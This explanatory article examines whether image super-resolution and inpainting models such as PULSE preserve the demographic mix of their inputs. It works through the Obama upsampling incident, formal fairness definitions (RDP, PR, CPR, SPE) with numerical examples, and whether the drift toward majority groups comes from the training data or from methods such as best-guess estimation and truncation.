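# Preserving the demographic mix of the input in image restoration and completion

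## What does it mean for a generated image to keep the demographic mix of its input?

Image restoration produces a full, sharp picture from one that has lost detail. Its most studied form, super-resolution or upsampling, turns a small, blocky image into a large one. Image completion, or inpainting, fills in a missing part of an image. Both now run on consumer devices. For example, Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action* shows a phone camera that captures only a few shapes and colours at 100x zoom and "fills in the rest of the missing information" with a generative model, a program that makes new images resembling its training data.

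Inventing missing detail does little harm when the detail is fur on a distant deer, but in a face it includes much of what people use to judge race, sex or age. A generator can return a face that fits the blurred picture but appears to belong to a different group from the person in the photograph. If this happens often, and mostly in one direction, the outputs will have a different demographic mix from the people in the original photographs. A generator keeps the demographic mix when each group appears among its outputs as often as the inputs imply. Most of the difficulty is in defining "as often as the inputs imply" exactly, which takes a few terms and one formula.

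### Why one small picture fits many faces

Shrinking a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel photograph of a face 32-fold in each dimension leaves an image of 32 by 32 pixels. Each remaining pixel replaces a block of 1,024 original pixels and holds roughly their average colour. The fold of an eyelid or the texture of hair falls inside a few blocks and disappears.

Nobody can recover the original large picture from the small one alone, because each colour channel has 1,024 known values and more than a million unknown ones. Any change to the large picture that preserves the block averages leaves the small one unchanged. In *PULSE*, the paper behind the best-known face upsampler, Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020) note that the set of large images that fit a given small one grows exponentially with the scale factor. They also print several plainly different faces that all shrink to the same input.

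*Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2021) uses three symbols. The original, x*, is the full image before any detail was lost. The input, y, is the low-resolution, cropped, masked or noisy version that the generator receives. The output, x̂, is the image that the generator produces from y. A group is a set of images that share an attribute, such as perceived race or age band. These attributes are called perceived because the face in an output belongs to no real person, so it has only the race or age that a viewer or classifier assigns to it.

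Three more terms are probabilities. The prior, p(x), is how common each possible image is before anyone has looked at the input. The likelihood, p(y | x), is the probability that a given original x would have produced this input. If the process is plain shrinking with a little noise, the likelihood is high for every face that shrinks to something very close to y and practically zero for all others. The posterior, p(x | y), is the distribution of possible originals once the input is known. Bayes' rule connects them:

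p(x | y) = p(y | x) · p(x) / p(y)

The probability of a candidate original, given the input, is the probability that the candidate would produce that input, times how common the candidate was to begin with, divided by the overall probability of the input. The divisor is the same for all candidates and only makes the probabilities add up to one.

Jalal and colleagues use an example with cats and dogs. Suppose 80% of the pictures in a collection show dogs and 20% show cats, and a cat is twice as likely as a dog to produce a particular blurred picture. The weight for "dog" is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and the weight for "cat" is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so the probability of a dog is 0.8 / 1.2, or two thirds, even though the picture looks more like a cat. Among 900 such inputs, about 600 would come from dogs and 300 from cats, which is the mix the inputs imply. A blurrier picture would move the probabilities back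 towards 80 to 20, and a sharper one would make them depend mostly on the picture itself.

No one can write down how common every possible face is, so in practice the prior comes from a model trained on a large collection of photographs. Two kinds of model are common in this literature. A GAN (generative adversarial network) is a pair of networks trained against each other, one to produce images and the other to tell them from real photographs. A diffusion model is trained to remove noise from photographs, and makes new images by starting from noise and removing the noise, usually over many steps.

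### How PULSE works

Earlier upsamplers were mostly trained on pairs of small and large images to keep the average pixel error low. Menon and colleagues show that this produces blur because the answer with the smallest expected squared error is a weighted average of all the faces that fit the input, and averaging removes fine details such as eyelashes. The blurred face keeps some of the input's ambiguity. PULSE (Photo Upsampling via Latent Space Exploration) instead returns one sharp face, which has an apparent race, sex and age.

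1. Take a face generator that somebody has already trained. Menon and colleagues used StyleGAN, a GAN from the chip maker Nvidia, which learned from 70,000 photographs on Flickr. It turns a list of 512 numbers into a face of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Each such list is a point in what researchers call the latent space.
2. Pick a starting point at random on the surface of a sphere in that space. Nearly all the points that the generator received in training lie close to this surface, and points far from it tend to give unrealistic faces.
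3. Generate the face at that point, shrink it to the size of the input, and measure how far the two small images differ. This is the downscaling loss, ‖DS(G(z)) − y‖, where z is the point, G the generator and DS the shrinking.
4. Move the point a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and put it back on the sphere.
5. Repeat for 100 steps, which takes about five seconds on one graphics processor, and return the face if its shrunken version is close enough to the input.

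(The working version gives each of StyleGAN's 18 layers its own list and penalises the lists for drifting apart, because a single list proved too inflexible to match the inputs.)

The procedure never uses the original image. It accepts any realistic face that matches the input when downscaled, and a second run from another starting point can produce a visibly different face. In Bayesian terms, the downscaling loss represents the likelihood, and the prior enters only through the generator and the sphere, which restrict the search to realistic faces. Nothing in the procedure makes faces appear in proportion to their probability.

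PULSE's enlargements look convincing. Forty raters gave them an average of 3.60 out of 5, against 3.74 for the real high-resolution photographs, so a viewer gets little warning that the detail is invented. In a cruder check on the blog AI Weirdness (2020), PULSE turned a shrunken picture of a plush giraffe into a human face with orange skin and glowing blue eyes. StyleGAN's prior contains almost only human faces, and no input can make PULSE produce an image that has zero probability under that prior.

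### The Obama image of June 2020

Duke University announced its researchers' tool, PULSE, in *Artificial Intelligence Makes Blurry Faces Look More Than 60 Times Sharper* (2020), saying that it could turn 16 by 16 pixels into 1,024 by 1,024 in a few seconds but could not identify anyone. On 19 June 2020 the programmer Denis Malimonov released Face Depixelizer, an easy-to-run version, in a post that DIYPhotography's *This AI turns pixelated faces into real portraits, but not without hiccups* reproduces. The next day, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 165*, a Twitter user posted the result for a pixelated portrait of Barack Obama that most people could still recognise. Obama has dark skin, black hair and brown eyes, but the generated face had white skin, blue eyes and brown hair, according to The Register's *Once again, racial biases show up in AI image databases* (2020).

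Other people quickly got similar results. Robert Osazuwa Ness, a machine-learning researcher, ran the PULSE code on a self-portrait and on a photograph of the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and both came out looking white. So did a picture of the actress Lucy Liu, according to The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020). The PULSE team acknowledged on GitHub that the tool produced white faces "much more frequently than faces of people of color". They had missed this because their test images came from CelebA HQ, a set of celebrity portraits in which close to 90% of the faces are white. They added a section on bias to the paper, along with a model card (a short statement of what a system is for and where it fails). Within a day, people were arguing over whether the training photographs or the search procedure was to blame.

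One picture is weak evidence, though. Mario Klingemann, an artist who works with AI, got more varied faces from the same StyleGAN and the same pixels by starting the search in different places. He told The Verge that there are probably millions of faces that reduce to that pixel pattern, all equally "correct". They are equal in likelihood, since each shrinks to the input, but not in posterior probability, which is higher for common kinds of face than for rare ones. A light-skinned face may well be among the candidates for a pixelated Obama, because a dark patch of pixels can come from dark skin in ordinary light or from lighter skin in shadow. Viewers ruled that out because they recognised Obama. Ness made much the same point to VICE, saying that the example had a strong effect because Obama is recognisable even when blurred.

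The repetition makes the episode hard to explain away as an unlucky draw. Sachit Menon, the paper's first author, who is Indian, told The Register that tests on himself sometimes worked but often produced a white face. But a handful of trials on photographs that people chose because they expected trouble can't measure how well a model keeps the demographic mix. Measuring that requires running many inputs from known groups and tallying the outputs.

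### How the goal differs from diversity

Complaints about race and sex in generated images often concern text-to-image systems, which make a picture from a written prompt. The prompt "A portrait of a surgeon" specifies neither, so if nearly every result is a white man, the system has reproduced a stereotype, and critics usually ask for more variety. But a blurred photograph already contains evidence about the person in it, so variety for its own sake can be a fault. Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* that when a generator's input, of whatever kind, specifies features the output should show, a diversity score alone doesn't measure whether the output matches the input. If 1,000 blurred portraits come from a retirement home, a generator that returns an even spread of ages produces a diverse set of images but gets most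 of the residents' ages wrong.

Jalal and colleagues similarly distinguish restoration from classification. Fairness rules for a classification task such as a loan decision typically require the decision to be independent, in some sense, of the applicant's race. In restoration, the output itself has an apparent race, and the aim is to match it to the original's, which is close to the opposite of independence.

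The two goals are closest when the input carries no information about the group. Laszkiewicz and colleagues built such inputs by averaging all the test faces of one race and shrinking the average to 4 by 4 pixels. They hold that a diverse upsampler should then favour no race over any other. Bayes' rule gives a slightly different answer. If the input is equally likely under every group, the posterior shares equal the prior shares, so they are uniform only if the groups were equally common to begin with. For a population that is 80% one group, favouring no group and following the evidence give different results, so someone has to choose between them.

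### Frequency and identity

None of this is a way to identify someone. The PULSE model card describes the outputs as "imaginary faces of people who do not exist" and rules out using them for identification. People still try to identify others from generated faces. In January 2026, after a masked US immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, social-media users asked the chatbot Grok to "unmask" the agent. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reported that the invented face spread with the name Steve Grove, whose source was unclear, and that at least two men of that name with no link to the shooting became targets of public anger.

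Cooper and Farid (2026) measured how far such a face can be from the real one. They had ChatGPT remove the mask from one photograph of a US senator 100 times, and used face-recognition software to compare each result with the senator's official portrait. The similarity scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.54, compared with averages of 0.71 for two real photographs of the same person and 0.04 for two different people of the same sex and race. The invented faces were therefore much closer to the senator's than a stranger's would typically be, but none reached the average for a real match. Ordinary upscaling has the same problem to a lesser degree. For *The Pixel 10 Pro's 100x zoom is Google's most controversial use* (2025), Android Authority ran a single low-resolution face through a diffusion upscaler eight times with identical settings, and the eyes, eyebrows and hairline varied between results.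 According to the article, Google has the phone turn off its diffusion zoom when it detects a person.

Preserving group frequencies is a weaker requirement than recovering each person's identity. Suppose 1,000 people send in blurred portraits and 300 of them are over sixty. The frequencies are preserved if about 300 of the outputs look over sixty, even if no output resembles its sender. Some older people can even come out young, as long as an equal number of younger people come out old. Recovering every identity would also preserve the frequencies, but a 32-fold reduction has destroyed the information needed to do that. The prior and the likelihood together still determine what the group frequencies should be, both for the whole crowd and for any single input. A generator can match the frequencies for the crowd and still get them wrong for a single input, for instance by rendering one blurred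 face as young in every run when half of the people who could have produced it are old.

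## Which frequencies should match, and can all the definitions hold at once?

"As often as the inputs imply" could refer to frequencies among all the people who submit pictures, among the members of one group, or among everyone who could have produced a particular input. Jalal and colleagues turned these possibilities into four definitions, which later benchmarks and critiques use as their starting point. Some of the four follow from others. Two of them conflict whenever one group makes up more than half of the population and the inputs leave any doubt about who belongs to it, as is usually the case with large collections of face photographs.

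### Four definitions

Call the groups c₁, c₂ and so on, and write P(x̂ ∈ cᵢ) for the probability that an output is in group i.

Representation demographic parity (RDP) concerns the hit rate, the share of the originals in a group whose outputs are also in that group. RDP holds when every group has the same hit rate:

P(x̂ ∈ cᵢ | x* ∈ cᵢ) = P(x̂ ∈ cⱼ | x* ∈ cⱼ) for all i and j

If 60% of blurred images of women are restored as women, the formula requires that 60% of blurred images of men be restored as men. The shared rate can take any value, and the remaining 40% can be restored as any other group.

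Proportional representation (PR) ignores individual hits and compares totals. Each group's share of the outputs equals its share of the originals:

P(x̂ ∈ cᵢ) = P(x* ∈ cᵢ) for all i

Conditional proportional representation (CPR) applies the same idea to each input separately:

P(x̂ ∈ cᵢ | y) = P(x* ∈ cᵢ | y) for all i and every input y

The right-hand side is the posterior probability of the group. If there is a one-third chance that a blurred picture shows someone over sixty, then a third of the faces the generator makes from it must look over sixty. A generator that always returns the same face for the same input can't do this, so CPR requires randomness wherever the input leaves the group in doubt. CPR is also hard to check. Labels for the originals and outputs are enough to calculate the other quantities, but CPR involves the posterior, and Jalal and colleagues point out that verifying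 it requires full knowledge of how the inputs arise and how common each image is.

Symmetric pairwise error (SPE) compares mistakes in opposite directions:

P(x̂ ∈ cᵢ, x* ∈ cⱼ) = P(x̂ ∈ cⱼ, x* ∈ cᵢ) for all i and j

One definition requires the number of Black people who appear White in the output to equal the number of White people who appear Black. It compares numbers of people rather than rates, which matters a great deal when the groups differ in size.

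### A population of 800 and 200

Suppose that 800 pictures show people from group A and 200 show people from group B, and that blurring leaves only enough information to tell whether a picture is A-like or B-like. Three quarters of the pictures from A are A-like, and so are half of the pictures from B. That makes 700 A-like pictures, 600 from A and 100 from B, and 300 B-like pictures, 200 from A and 100 from B. The posterior probability of A is therefore 600/700, or 6/7, for an A-like picture and 200/300, or 2/3, for a B-like one. Even a B-like picture probably comes from A, because A is four times as large as B.

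A generator that always outputs A puts 800 people in the right group. No other rule can do better, because A is the better guess for both kinds of input. The generator also removes B from the outputs.

Now suppose the generator copies the posterior, giving A with probability 6/7 for an A-like input and 2/3 for a B-like one. CPR holds by construction. Among the 800 people in A, 1/7 of the 600 with A-like pictures and 1/3 of the 200 with B-like pictures come out as B, about 152 in total. Among the 200 people in B, 6/7 of the 100 with A-like pictures and 2/3 of the 100 with B-like pictures come out as A, also about 152. The outputs are therefore 80% A and 20% B, matching the population. But because B is a smaller group, the same number of errors leaves it with a hit rate of only 24%, compared with 81% for A.

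Equal hit rates require a different rule. If the generator outputs B for every B-like picture and A for 80% of the A-like ones, both groups have a hit rate of 60%, the highest equal rate these inputs allow. However, B then makes up 44% of the outputs, although it is only a fifth of the population.

The table adds one more rule, which ignores the picture and outputs A 80% of the time.

| Rule | Outputs in A and B | A comes out as B | B comes out as A | Hit rate, A | Hit rate, B | Definitions met |
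|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1,000 and 0 | 0 | 200 | 100% | 0% | none |
| Copy the posterior | 800 and 200 | 152 | 152 | 81% | 24% | CPR, SPE, PR |
| Ignore the picture | 800 and 200 | 160 | 160 | 80% | 20% | SPE, PR |
| Equal hit rates | 560 and 440 | 320 | 80 | 60% | 60% | RDP |

### Which definitions follow from which

It is no accident that copying the posterior made the errors symmetric. Jalal and colleagues prove that CPR always implies SPE, and the proof rests on the fact that a generator sees y and nothing else. Once y is fixed, a person's true group has no further influence on what comes out. In the language of probability, x* and x̂ are independent given y. So for one input, the probability that the person is in group j and the output in group i is a product:

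P(x̂ ∈ cᵢ | y) · P(x* ∈ cⱼ | y)

Under CPR, outputs and originals have the same group probabilities for that input. One can therefore swap x̂ and x* in both factors without changing the result:

P(x* ∈ cᵢ | y) · P(x̂ ∈ cⱼ | y)

The probabilities of the two opposite mistakes are equal for every input, so they are equal on average over all inputs, which is what SPE requires. With the numbers above, the A-like pictures contribute about 86 errors in each direction (700 × 6/7 × 1/7) and the B-like pictures about 67 (300 × 2/3 × 1/3).

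SPE in turn implies PR if the groups form a partition, meaning that every original and every output is in exactly one group. A group's share of the outputs is the sum of what it receives from each group, itself included:

P(x̂ ∈ cᵢ) = Σⱼ P(x̂ ∈ cᵢ, x* ∈ cⱼ) = Σⱼ P(x̂ ∈ cⱼ, x* ∈ cᵢ) = P(x* ∈ cᵢ)

SPE justifies the middle step because each group loses as much to another group through errors as it gains from that group. The condition about partitions matters because some outputs may be so garbled that they belong to no group. The sums then no longer cover every case, and a group can shrink even though all the listed errors balance. CPR implies PR without this condition, because averaging both sides of the CPR formula over y gives PR.

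None of these implications holds in reverse. The rule that ignores the picture satisfies PR and SPE but fails CPR, since it outputs A 80% of the time for A-like inputs, where the posterior probability of A is 86%. A generator could even satisfy PR for every possible group by discarding the input and returning a random face from the prior, which would be useless as restoration. PR also doesn't imply SPE once there are three groups. If the groups are equal in size and a tenth of the first comes out as the second, a tenth of the second as the third, and a tenth of the third as the first, the totals are unchanged, but no error has a counterpart in the opposite direction.

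Laszkiewicz and colleagues use three equal groups, labelled White, Black and Asian, to separate PR from RDP. In their example of RDP without PR, every group has a hit rate of 50%, and every Black or Asian person whose output misses comes out White. With 300 people in each group, 150 Black and 150 Asian people join the 150 White people whose outputs are right, so White faces make up half of the outputs although White people are a third of the population. Black and Asian faces make up a quarter each. Comparing hit rates alone would not reveal this imbalance, which grows as groups are added. With seven equal groups, hit rates of 50% and all other groups' misses going to one favoured group, that group would still make up half of the outputs but only a seventh of the originals.

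In their example of PR without RDP, White faces always keep their race in the output and Black and Asian faces never do, yet each group still makes up a third of the outputs. This is only possible if all the Black faces come out Asian and all the Asian faces come out Black. The errors are then symmetric too, so a generator can satisfy both PR and SPE while misrepresenting every member of two groups.

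### Why equal shares and equal hit rates collide

In the example where every group has a hit rate of 50%, PR would have held along with RDP if each group's misses had been split equally between the other two. But when one group is a majority, no redistribution of the errors can make both hold.

Suppose the majority makes up a share p > 1/2 of the population and RDP holds with a common hit rate h. If the input doesn't always determine whether a person is in the majority, some people must be restored as members of the wrong group, and since all groups have the same hit rate, h is below 1 for all of them. The majority then loses a share (1 − h)p of the population to other groups. Those groups make up only 1 − p of the population, so the majority can gain at most (1 − h)(1 − p) from them. This is less than it loses, because p is larger than 1 − p, so the majority's share shrinks and PR fails.

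The same arithmetic shows that the shortfall is at least (1 − h)(2p − 1). With 80% in group A and a hit rate of 60%, that is 0.4 × 0.6, or 24 percentage points, which is how A fell from 80% of the population to 56% of the outputs. Sharper inputs reduce the conflict. In a set of portraits that is 90% white, like the celebrity photographs used to test PULSE, an upsampler with a hit rate of 90% in every group would cut the white share to 82% at most. At a hit rate of 99%, the share would be about 89%, a gap that few tests would detect. The theorem rules out an exact match in both senses at once, but the size of the mismatch in practice depends on how much information the blurring has destroyed.

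The conflict doesn't arise with two groups of equal size, because equal numbers of errors are then also equal error rates, so SPE implies RDP. With three or more groups and no majority, the argument above no longer applies, but a generator still may not be able to meet both definitions with the inputs it has. *Perceptual Fairness in Image Restoration* (Ohayon, Elad and Michaeli, 2024) proves a similar conflict involving majorities for a measure of fairness based on distances between sets of images.

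### The answer depends on who draws the groups

Whether a majority exists depends on how the groups are defined. Jalal and colleagues give several reasons to distrust any particular set of definitions. Nobody has settled whether South Asians are a separate group or part of a larger Asian group, or whether to divide each race further by sex. Race also has several dimensions. Self-identified race predicts voting better, while the race that others perceive is more informative about discrimination. They cite Howell and Emerson (2017), who measured race in five ways and got widely different readings of the same data. The people who choose the categories also may not care about the interests of the people being categorized.

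They therefore look for algorithms that are oblivious, which means that they meet a definition for every choice of groups without being told what the groups are. RDP fails this test quickly. Suppose that a generator has the same hit rate h for South Asians, East Asians and White people, and consider what happens when an auditor merges the two Asian groups. A South Asian face that comes out East Asian was a miss before the merger and is a hit after it. Let α be the South Asian share of all Asians, q_SE the rate at which South Asians come out East Asian, and q_ES the reverse. The hit rate for Asians as a whole is then

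h + α · q_SE + (1 − α) · q_ES

RDP for the two groups Asian and White requires this to equal the White hit rate, which is still h, so the two extra terms must add up to zero. Neither can be negative and α is strictly between 0 and 1, so both confusion rates must be zero. If instead a tenth of each Asian group comes out as the other, and h is 60%, the merged group has a hit rate of 70% against 60% for White people, so the same generator satisfies RDP for the three original groups but not for the two merged ones.

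Jalal and colleagues state this theorem more strongly than their proof allows. They assume only that the inputs can't perfectly distinguish the two subgroups, and conclude that no algorithm can satisfy RDP for both sets of groups. The proof shows only that a generator satisfying both must never confuse the subgroups in its outputs. A generator could manage that by turning every ambiguous Asian face White, then spoiling enough White faces to bring their hit rate down to the same level. RDP would hold for both sets of groups, but nobody would want such a generator, so the loophole counts more against RDP than in its favor.

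The loophole disappears when RDP has to hold for all possible groups. Suppose a generator sometimes turns a certain face into a different face. An auditor can put both faces in one large group, then split it so that the faces are in different subgroups. The generator now confuses the two subgroups, and the previous argument shows that RDP can't hold both before and after the split. Because an auditor can do this with any error, only perfect reconstruction satisfies RDP obliviously, and a blurred input makes perfect reconstruction impossible. An upsampler can therefore satisfy RDP only for particular lists of groups, and there is always another list on which it fails.

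CPR, by contrast, can hold for every possible set of faces at once, because outputs that follow the posterior exactly for each input also match it on every set. Only posterior sampling, which draws each output at random from the posterior, achieves this.

Ohayon and colleagues show the dependence on grouping in real restoration methods. They made four sets of 1,356 synthetic portraits by using a text-guided image model to turn celebrity photographs into old or young, Asian or non-Asian versions. They then shrank the portraits, restored them with up to 11 published methods, and counted hits with FairFace, a classifier that labels faces by race and age. When a hit required both the right age band and the right ethnicity, most methods had about the same hit rate for old Asian and old non-Asian faces. When the researchers scored ethnicity alone, the old non-Asian faces kept their ethnicity more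 often than the old Asian faces did, while age survived about equally well in both groups. The combined label had hidden the difference in ethnicity. This can happen because a method that makes almost everybody look young will score near zero on the combined label for old faces, however it treats ethnicity. At a 32-fold reduction, both combined hit rates were close to zero. The portraits were synthetic and the same classifier both selected and scored them, so the size of the gap may not carry over to photographs, but the masking effect doesn't depend on that size.

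*Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (Jung, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) takes a middle course between naming a few groups and covering all of them. It reports the largest gap between the outputs and a reference population across a chosen family of overlapping groups, such as all combinations of two attributes. This extends PR to many groups at once and lets the auditor decide how fine the divisions may get. Finer divisions need more images, because the number of combinations grows so fast that each one would soon contain too few faces for a useful count.

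### Equal treatment or equal success

RDP and PR conflict mathematically, but which of them to give up is not a mathematical question. In the 80/20 population, switching from the rule that copies the posterior to the rule with equal hit rates means that about 72 more people in B and about 168 fewer people in A come out in their own group. Someone who counts every person equally will think this a bad trade, while someone who thinks members of B should have the same chance as members of A will accept it.

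Jalal and colleagues describe the stance behind CPR as treating individuals equally, and hence representing groups in proportion to their size. Any generator, even one that always outputs A, gives two people who send identical pictures the same odds, because it can't tell them apart. CPR also requires that each person who could have sent the picture count once when the generator sets those odds. The rule with equal hit rates badly violates this requirement. Of the 300 people with B-like pictures, 200 are in A, but none of them ever comes out in A. Group A's average is still fairly high because its members with A-like pictures come out in A 80% of the time.

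This is a general weakness of averages, and Jalal and colleagues raise it against both RDP and PR. A user whose own picture comes out wrong "may not be mollified" to hear that other members of the group did well. They don't require the same success for every individual either, because some pictures are harder to restore than others and the hardest would limit everyone's accuracy. CPR is their compromise. They also see a practical benefit in its randomness, because dissatisfied users can run the generator again until the result represents them. But in the 80/20 population, a member of A needs on average between one and two attempts, while a member of B needs three with a B-like picture and seven with an A-like one.

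That unevenness is the main objection to CPR, and Jalal and colleagues raise it themselves. CPR equalises the number of errors in each direction, so when there are two groups, their error rates are inversely proportional to their sizes. A group a quarter the size of the other has four times the error rate, here 76% against 19%, and a group that makes up 2% of the population would have 49 times the error rate of the rest. Sharper inputs lower both rates but do not change their ratio. Members of B can fairly complain that the service works for four out of five of their neighbours but for fewer than one in four members of B, only because their group is smaller.

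In reply, Jalal and colleagues concede that other philosophical positions exist, and that theirs conflicts with the idea that historically oppressed minorities deserve particular attention. Anyone who holds that idea can give the smaller groups more weight before sampling, which makes RDP achievable for a chosen partition. But weighting can only help groups the designer has listed, and they think an oblivious method has its greatest advantage for overlooked groups that lack the power to get a designer's attention. This is a good answer where people disagree about the groups. It is much weaker where everyone agrees which group has been treated worst, because CPR then guarantees only that this group has the same number of errors as a far larger one.

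RDP has its own flaw as a standard of equal success, because equal failure satisfies it. A generator that returned a blank image to everyone would have a hit rate of zero in every group and would therefore meet RDP. Anyone who prefers RDP on moral grounds presumably also wants the shared hit rate to be as high as possible, which the formula doesn't require.

Laszkiewicz and colleagues think the choice of definition should depend on the purpose. They favor RDP for decompression, where someone stores small images to save space and enlarges them later, a use they admit is hypothetical. The enlarged picture should then show what the stored one showed, and the process should not work better for some groups than for others. They favor PR for producing synthetic training data with small images as rough guidance. Nobody needs any particular face back, but the finished collection should have the right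 proportions. They have a balanced collection in mind, which PR produces only if the guiding images are balanced too. They also advise against dropping either definition completely, which seems right given how much each misses in the three-group examples.

Researchers who study text-to-image generators have a similar debate, with terms confusingly close to those used in restoration. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, sort that field's targets into three families. "Demographic parity" there means equal shares for all groups whatever the real statistics are, unlike RDP. "Proportional representation" means agreement with an outside source such as a census or labour statistics, whereas in restoration the standard is the set of originals. "Performance parity", under which a model works equally well for every group, is the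 family related to RDP. They find no single accepted definition, and they note that most studies set a target without specifying how large a deviation would count as a failure. The four definitions of Jalal and colleagues also set no such threshold, since all of them are exact equalities.

Some work in that field now leaves the choice to the user. Jung and colleagues say that equal shares suit a prompt for a chief executive, while historical shares suit one for German soldiers in 1943. They call choosing the reference population a main challenge of their method. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes a system in which the user picks a target, such as equal shares, regional statistics or their own figures, and a language model rewrites the prompt into separate versions for each group.

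A blurred photograph leaves less room for choice than a prompt does, but the posterior still depends on a prior, which describes some population. If the people sending in pictures were half A and half B, the probability of A would be 60% instead of 86% for an A-like input, and 33% instead of 67% for a B-like one. A generator can therefore treat individuals equally only relative to a particular population, and one that satisfies CPR for the people in its training photographs can violate it for the people who use it.

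## Is the drift towards the majority caused by the data or by the method?

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, blamed the training photographs for the Obama image. In tweets that The Gradient collected, he wrote that PULSE makes everyone look white because its network was trained mainly on pictures of white people, and that the same system trained on a dataset from Senegal would make everyone look African. Mario Klingemann blamed the search, because he had got more varied faces from the same pixels by starting it at different random points. Clark (2020), in *Import AI 202*, quotes him as saying that StyleGAN is "perfectly capable of producing diverse faces" and that PULSE's algorithm fails to capture them.

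Neither man had strong evidence. The Senegal experiment was hypothetical. Clark warns that Klingemann wasn't using exactly the same components as PULSE, and Zentralwerkstatt's blog post *There Is No (Real Life) Use Case for Face Super Resolution* rates his results as only marginally better. Timnit Gebru, who studies fairness in AI, objected to reducing the harms of such systems to dataset bias. According to VentureBeat, LeCun then said in a 17-tweet thread that he had never meant data was the only cause, but that PULSE's bias did come from the data.

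Menon and colleagues tested several explanations when they revised their paper. They changed the radius of the sphere to which the search was confined, in case faces of people of color lay in sparse parts of StyleGAN's latent space that the search was missing, but this made no apparent difference. They also checked whether the search failed more often for some groups. On photographs from FairFace, a collection with race labels, it found a face that matched the input for 79% of Black people, 83% of White people and 87% to 90% of people in each other group. White people had the second-lowest rate, so failed searches can't explain a drift towards white faces. Finally, they tried many random starting points, as Klingemann had, and saw no effect, though they describe this test in a single sentence without figures.

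That left StyleGAN itself as the possible cause. In an analysis by Salminen and colleagues, 72.6% of its faces were White and 10.1% Black. That majority alone doesn't explain why nearly every returned face is White. Some step must turn the majority into a near-certainty, and choosing the single best answer does this.

### How the best guess removes a minority

For two groups, A and B, Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds:

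P(A | y) / P(B | y) = [p(y | A) / p(y | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

Jalal and colleagues consider a population that is 80% A and inputs so blurred that a member of B is at most twice as likely as a member of A to produce any given input. The prior odds are 4 to 1 in favor of A, and the input can at most halve them, so the posterior odds are at least 2 to 1 and the probability of A is at least two thirds. Someone who has to name one group will be right most often by naming the one with the higher posterior probability, which here is A for every input.

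The earlier example of 800 people in A and 200 in B is a case of this, with a ratio of exactly 2 for B-like pictures.

More generally, B disappears whenever no input is more than P(A)/P(B) times as likely to come from B as from A. That threshold can be high. *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) reports that people who labeled 1,000 random photographs from FFHQ, the Flickr collection used to train StyleGAN, classed 69% as showing white people and 4% as showing Black people. At those proportions, a blurred picture must be more than 17 times as likely to come from a Black person as from a white one before "Black" becomes the better guess.

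The best guess also makes the mix of outputs change abruptly. Suppose A's share of the population rises from 66% to 67% and nothing else changes. At 66%, B is still slightly more probable for B-like pictures, which are about a third of the total, so a third of the outputs show B. At 67%, A is slightly more probable for those pictures too, and no output shows B. The data determine which side of the threshold an input is on, but the method turns a one-point difference in the population into a difference of about 33 points in the outputs.

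A search for the single most probable image compares individual faces rather than groups, so it does not necessarily favor the majority. Suppose that, for some input, 60% of the posterior probability is spread evenly over 100 faces from group A and 40% over 50 faces from group B. Each A face has a probability of 0.6% and each B face 0.8%, so the search always returns a face from B, although A is the more probable group. Such a search favors groups whose faces are very similar to one another, but it still replaces a 60/40 mix with a single group.

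PULSE doesn't strictly look for the best guess either, since it accepts any face that fits, but in practice it acts much like a method that does. When Jalal and colleagues trained its generator on 80% dogs and then on 80% cats, the errors fell overwhelmingly on whichever animal was in the minority. This supports the direction of LeCun's prediction about Senegal. It also supports Klingemann, because a method that followed the posterior would have turned about as many dogs into cats as cats into dogs.

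### Averages, fixed answers and lost variety

Upsamplers that minimise mean squared error reach a similar result because the output that minimises this error is the average of the possible faces, weighted by posterior probability. If skin brightness is 0.8 for everyone in A and 0.3 for everyone in B, the average is 0.73 for an A-like picture and 0.63 for a B-like one. Both are closer to A's value, so a viewer would probably assign both blurred faces to A. Some upsamplers add a second network that penalises unrealistic images, which Menon and colleagues describe as dragging the average towards the set of realistic faces. The nearest realistic face will usually belong to A as well.

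During the 2020 argument, the researcher El Mahdi El Mhamdi tweeted that, even with the whole American population as training data, squared error would make almost everyone look white, while absolute error might make more people look Black. Whether absolute error has that effect depends on the input. Minimising it gives the median, which in the brightness example is the value of whichever group has more than half of the posterior probability. For a B-like picture, the median is 0.8, which is lighter than the average. The median is darker than the average only where B is the more probable group. El Mhamdi was still right that changing the loss function changes the outputs even when the data stay the same.

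Other upsamplers use a deterministic encoder, a network that maps each input to one point in a generator's latent space. One example is pixel2style2pixel, which Laszkiewicz and colleagues included in their benchmark. Such an encoder has no randomness, so it can't satisfy CPR, and in the 80/20 example it can't even match the overall proportions. With only two kinds of input, a fixed rule can make B 0%, 30%, 70% or 100% of the outputs, but not 20%. Real inputs vary more finely, so an encoder could match the overall proportions, but training it for accuracy doesn't optimize for that.

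Some methods lose variety before they have seen any input. Many people who generate images with GANs use truncation, which moves every latent point part of the way towards the average point:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Here w is the original point, w̄ the average and ψ a number between 0 and 1. At ψ = 1 nothing changes, and at ψ = 0 every output is the same average face. Maluleke and colleagues measured the effect of truncation on StyleGAN2-ADA, a later version of StyleGAN. Without truncation, the generator reproduced the racial mix of its training photographs to within sampling error, whether these were FFHQ or sets built to contain 20%, 50% or 80% Black faces. With FFHQ and ψ = 0.5, the share of Black faces fell from 4% to 0%. When 80% of the training faces were Black, truncation made the outputs more uniformly Black, so it amplifies whatever majority the data contain. Truncation remains popular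 because it makes pictures look better. Raters preferred faces made at ψ = 0.5 to untruncated ones in 59% of comparisons.

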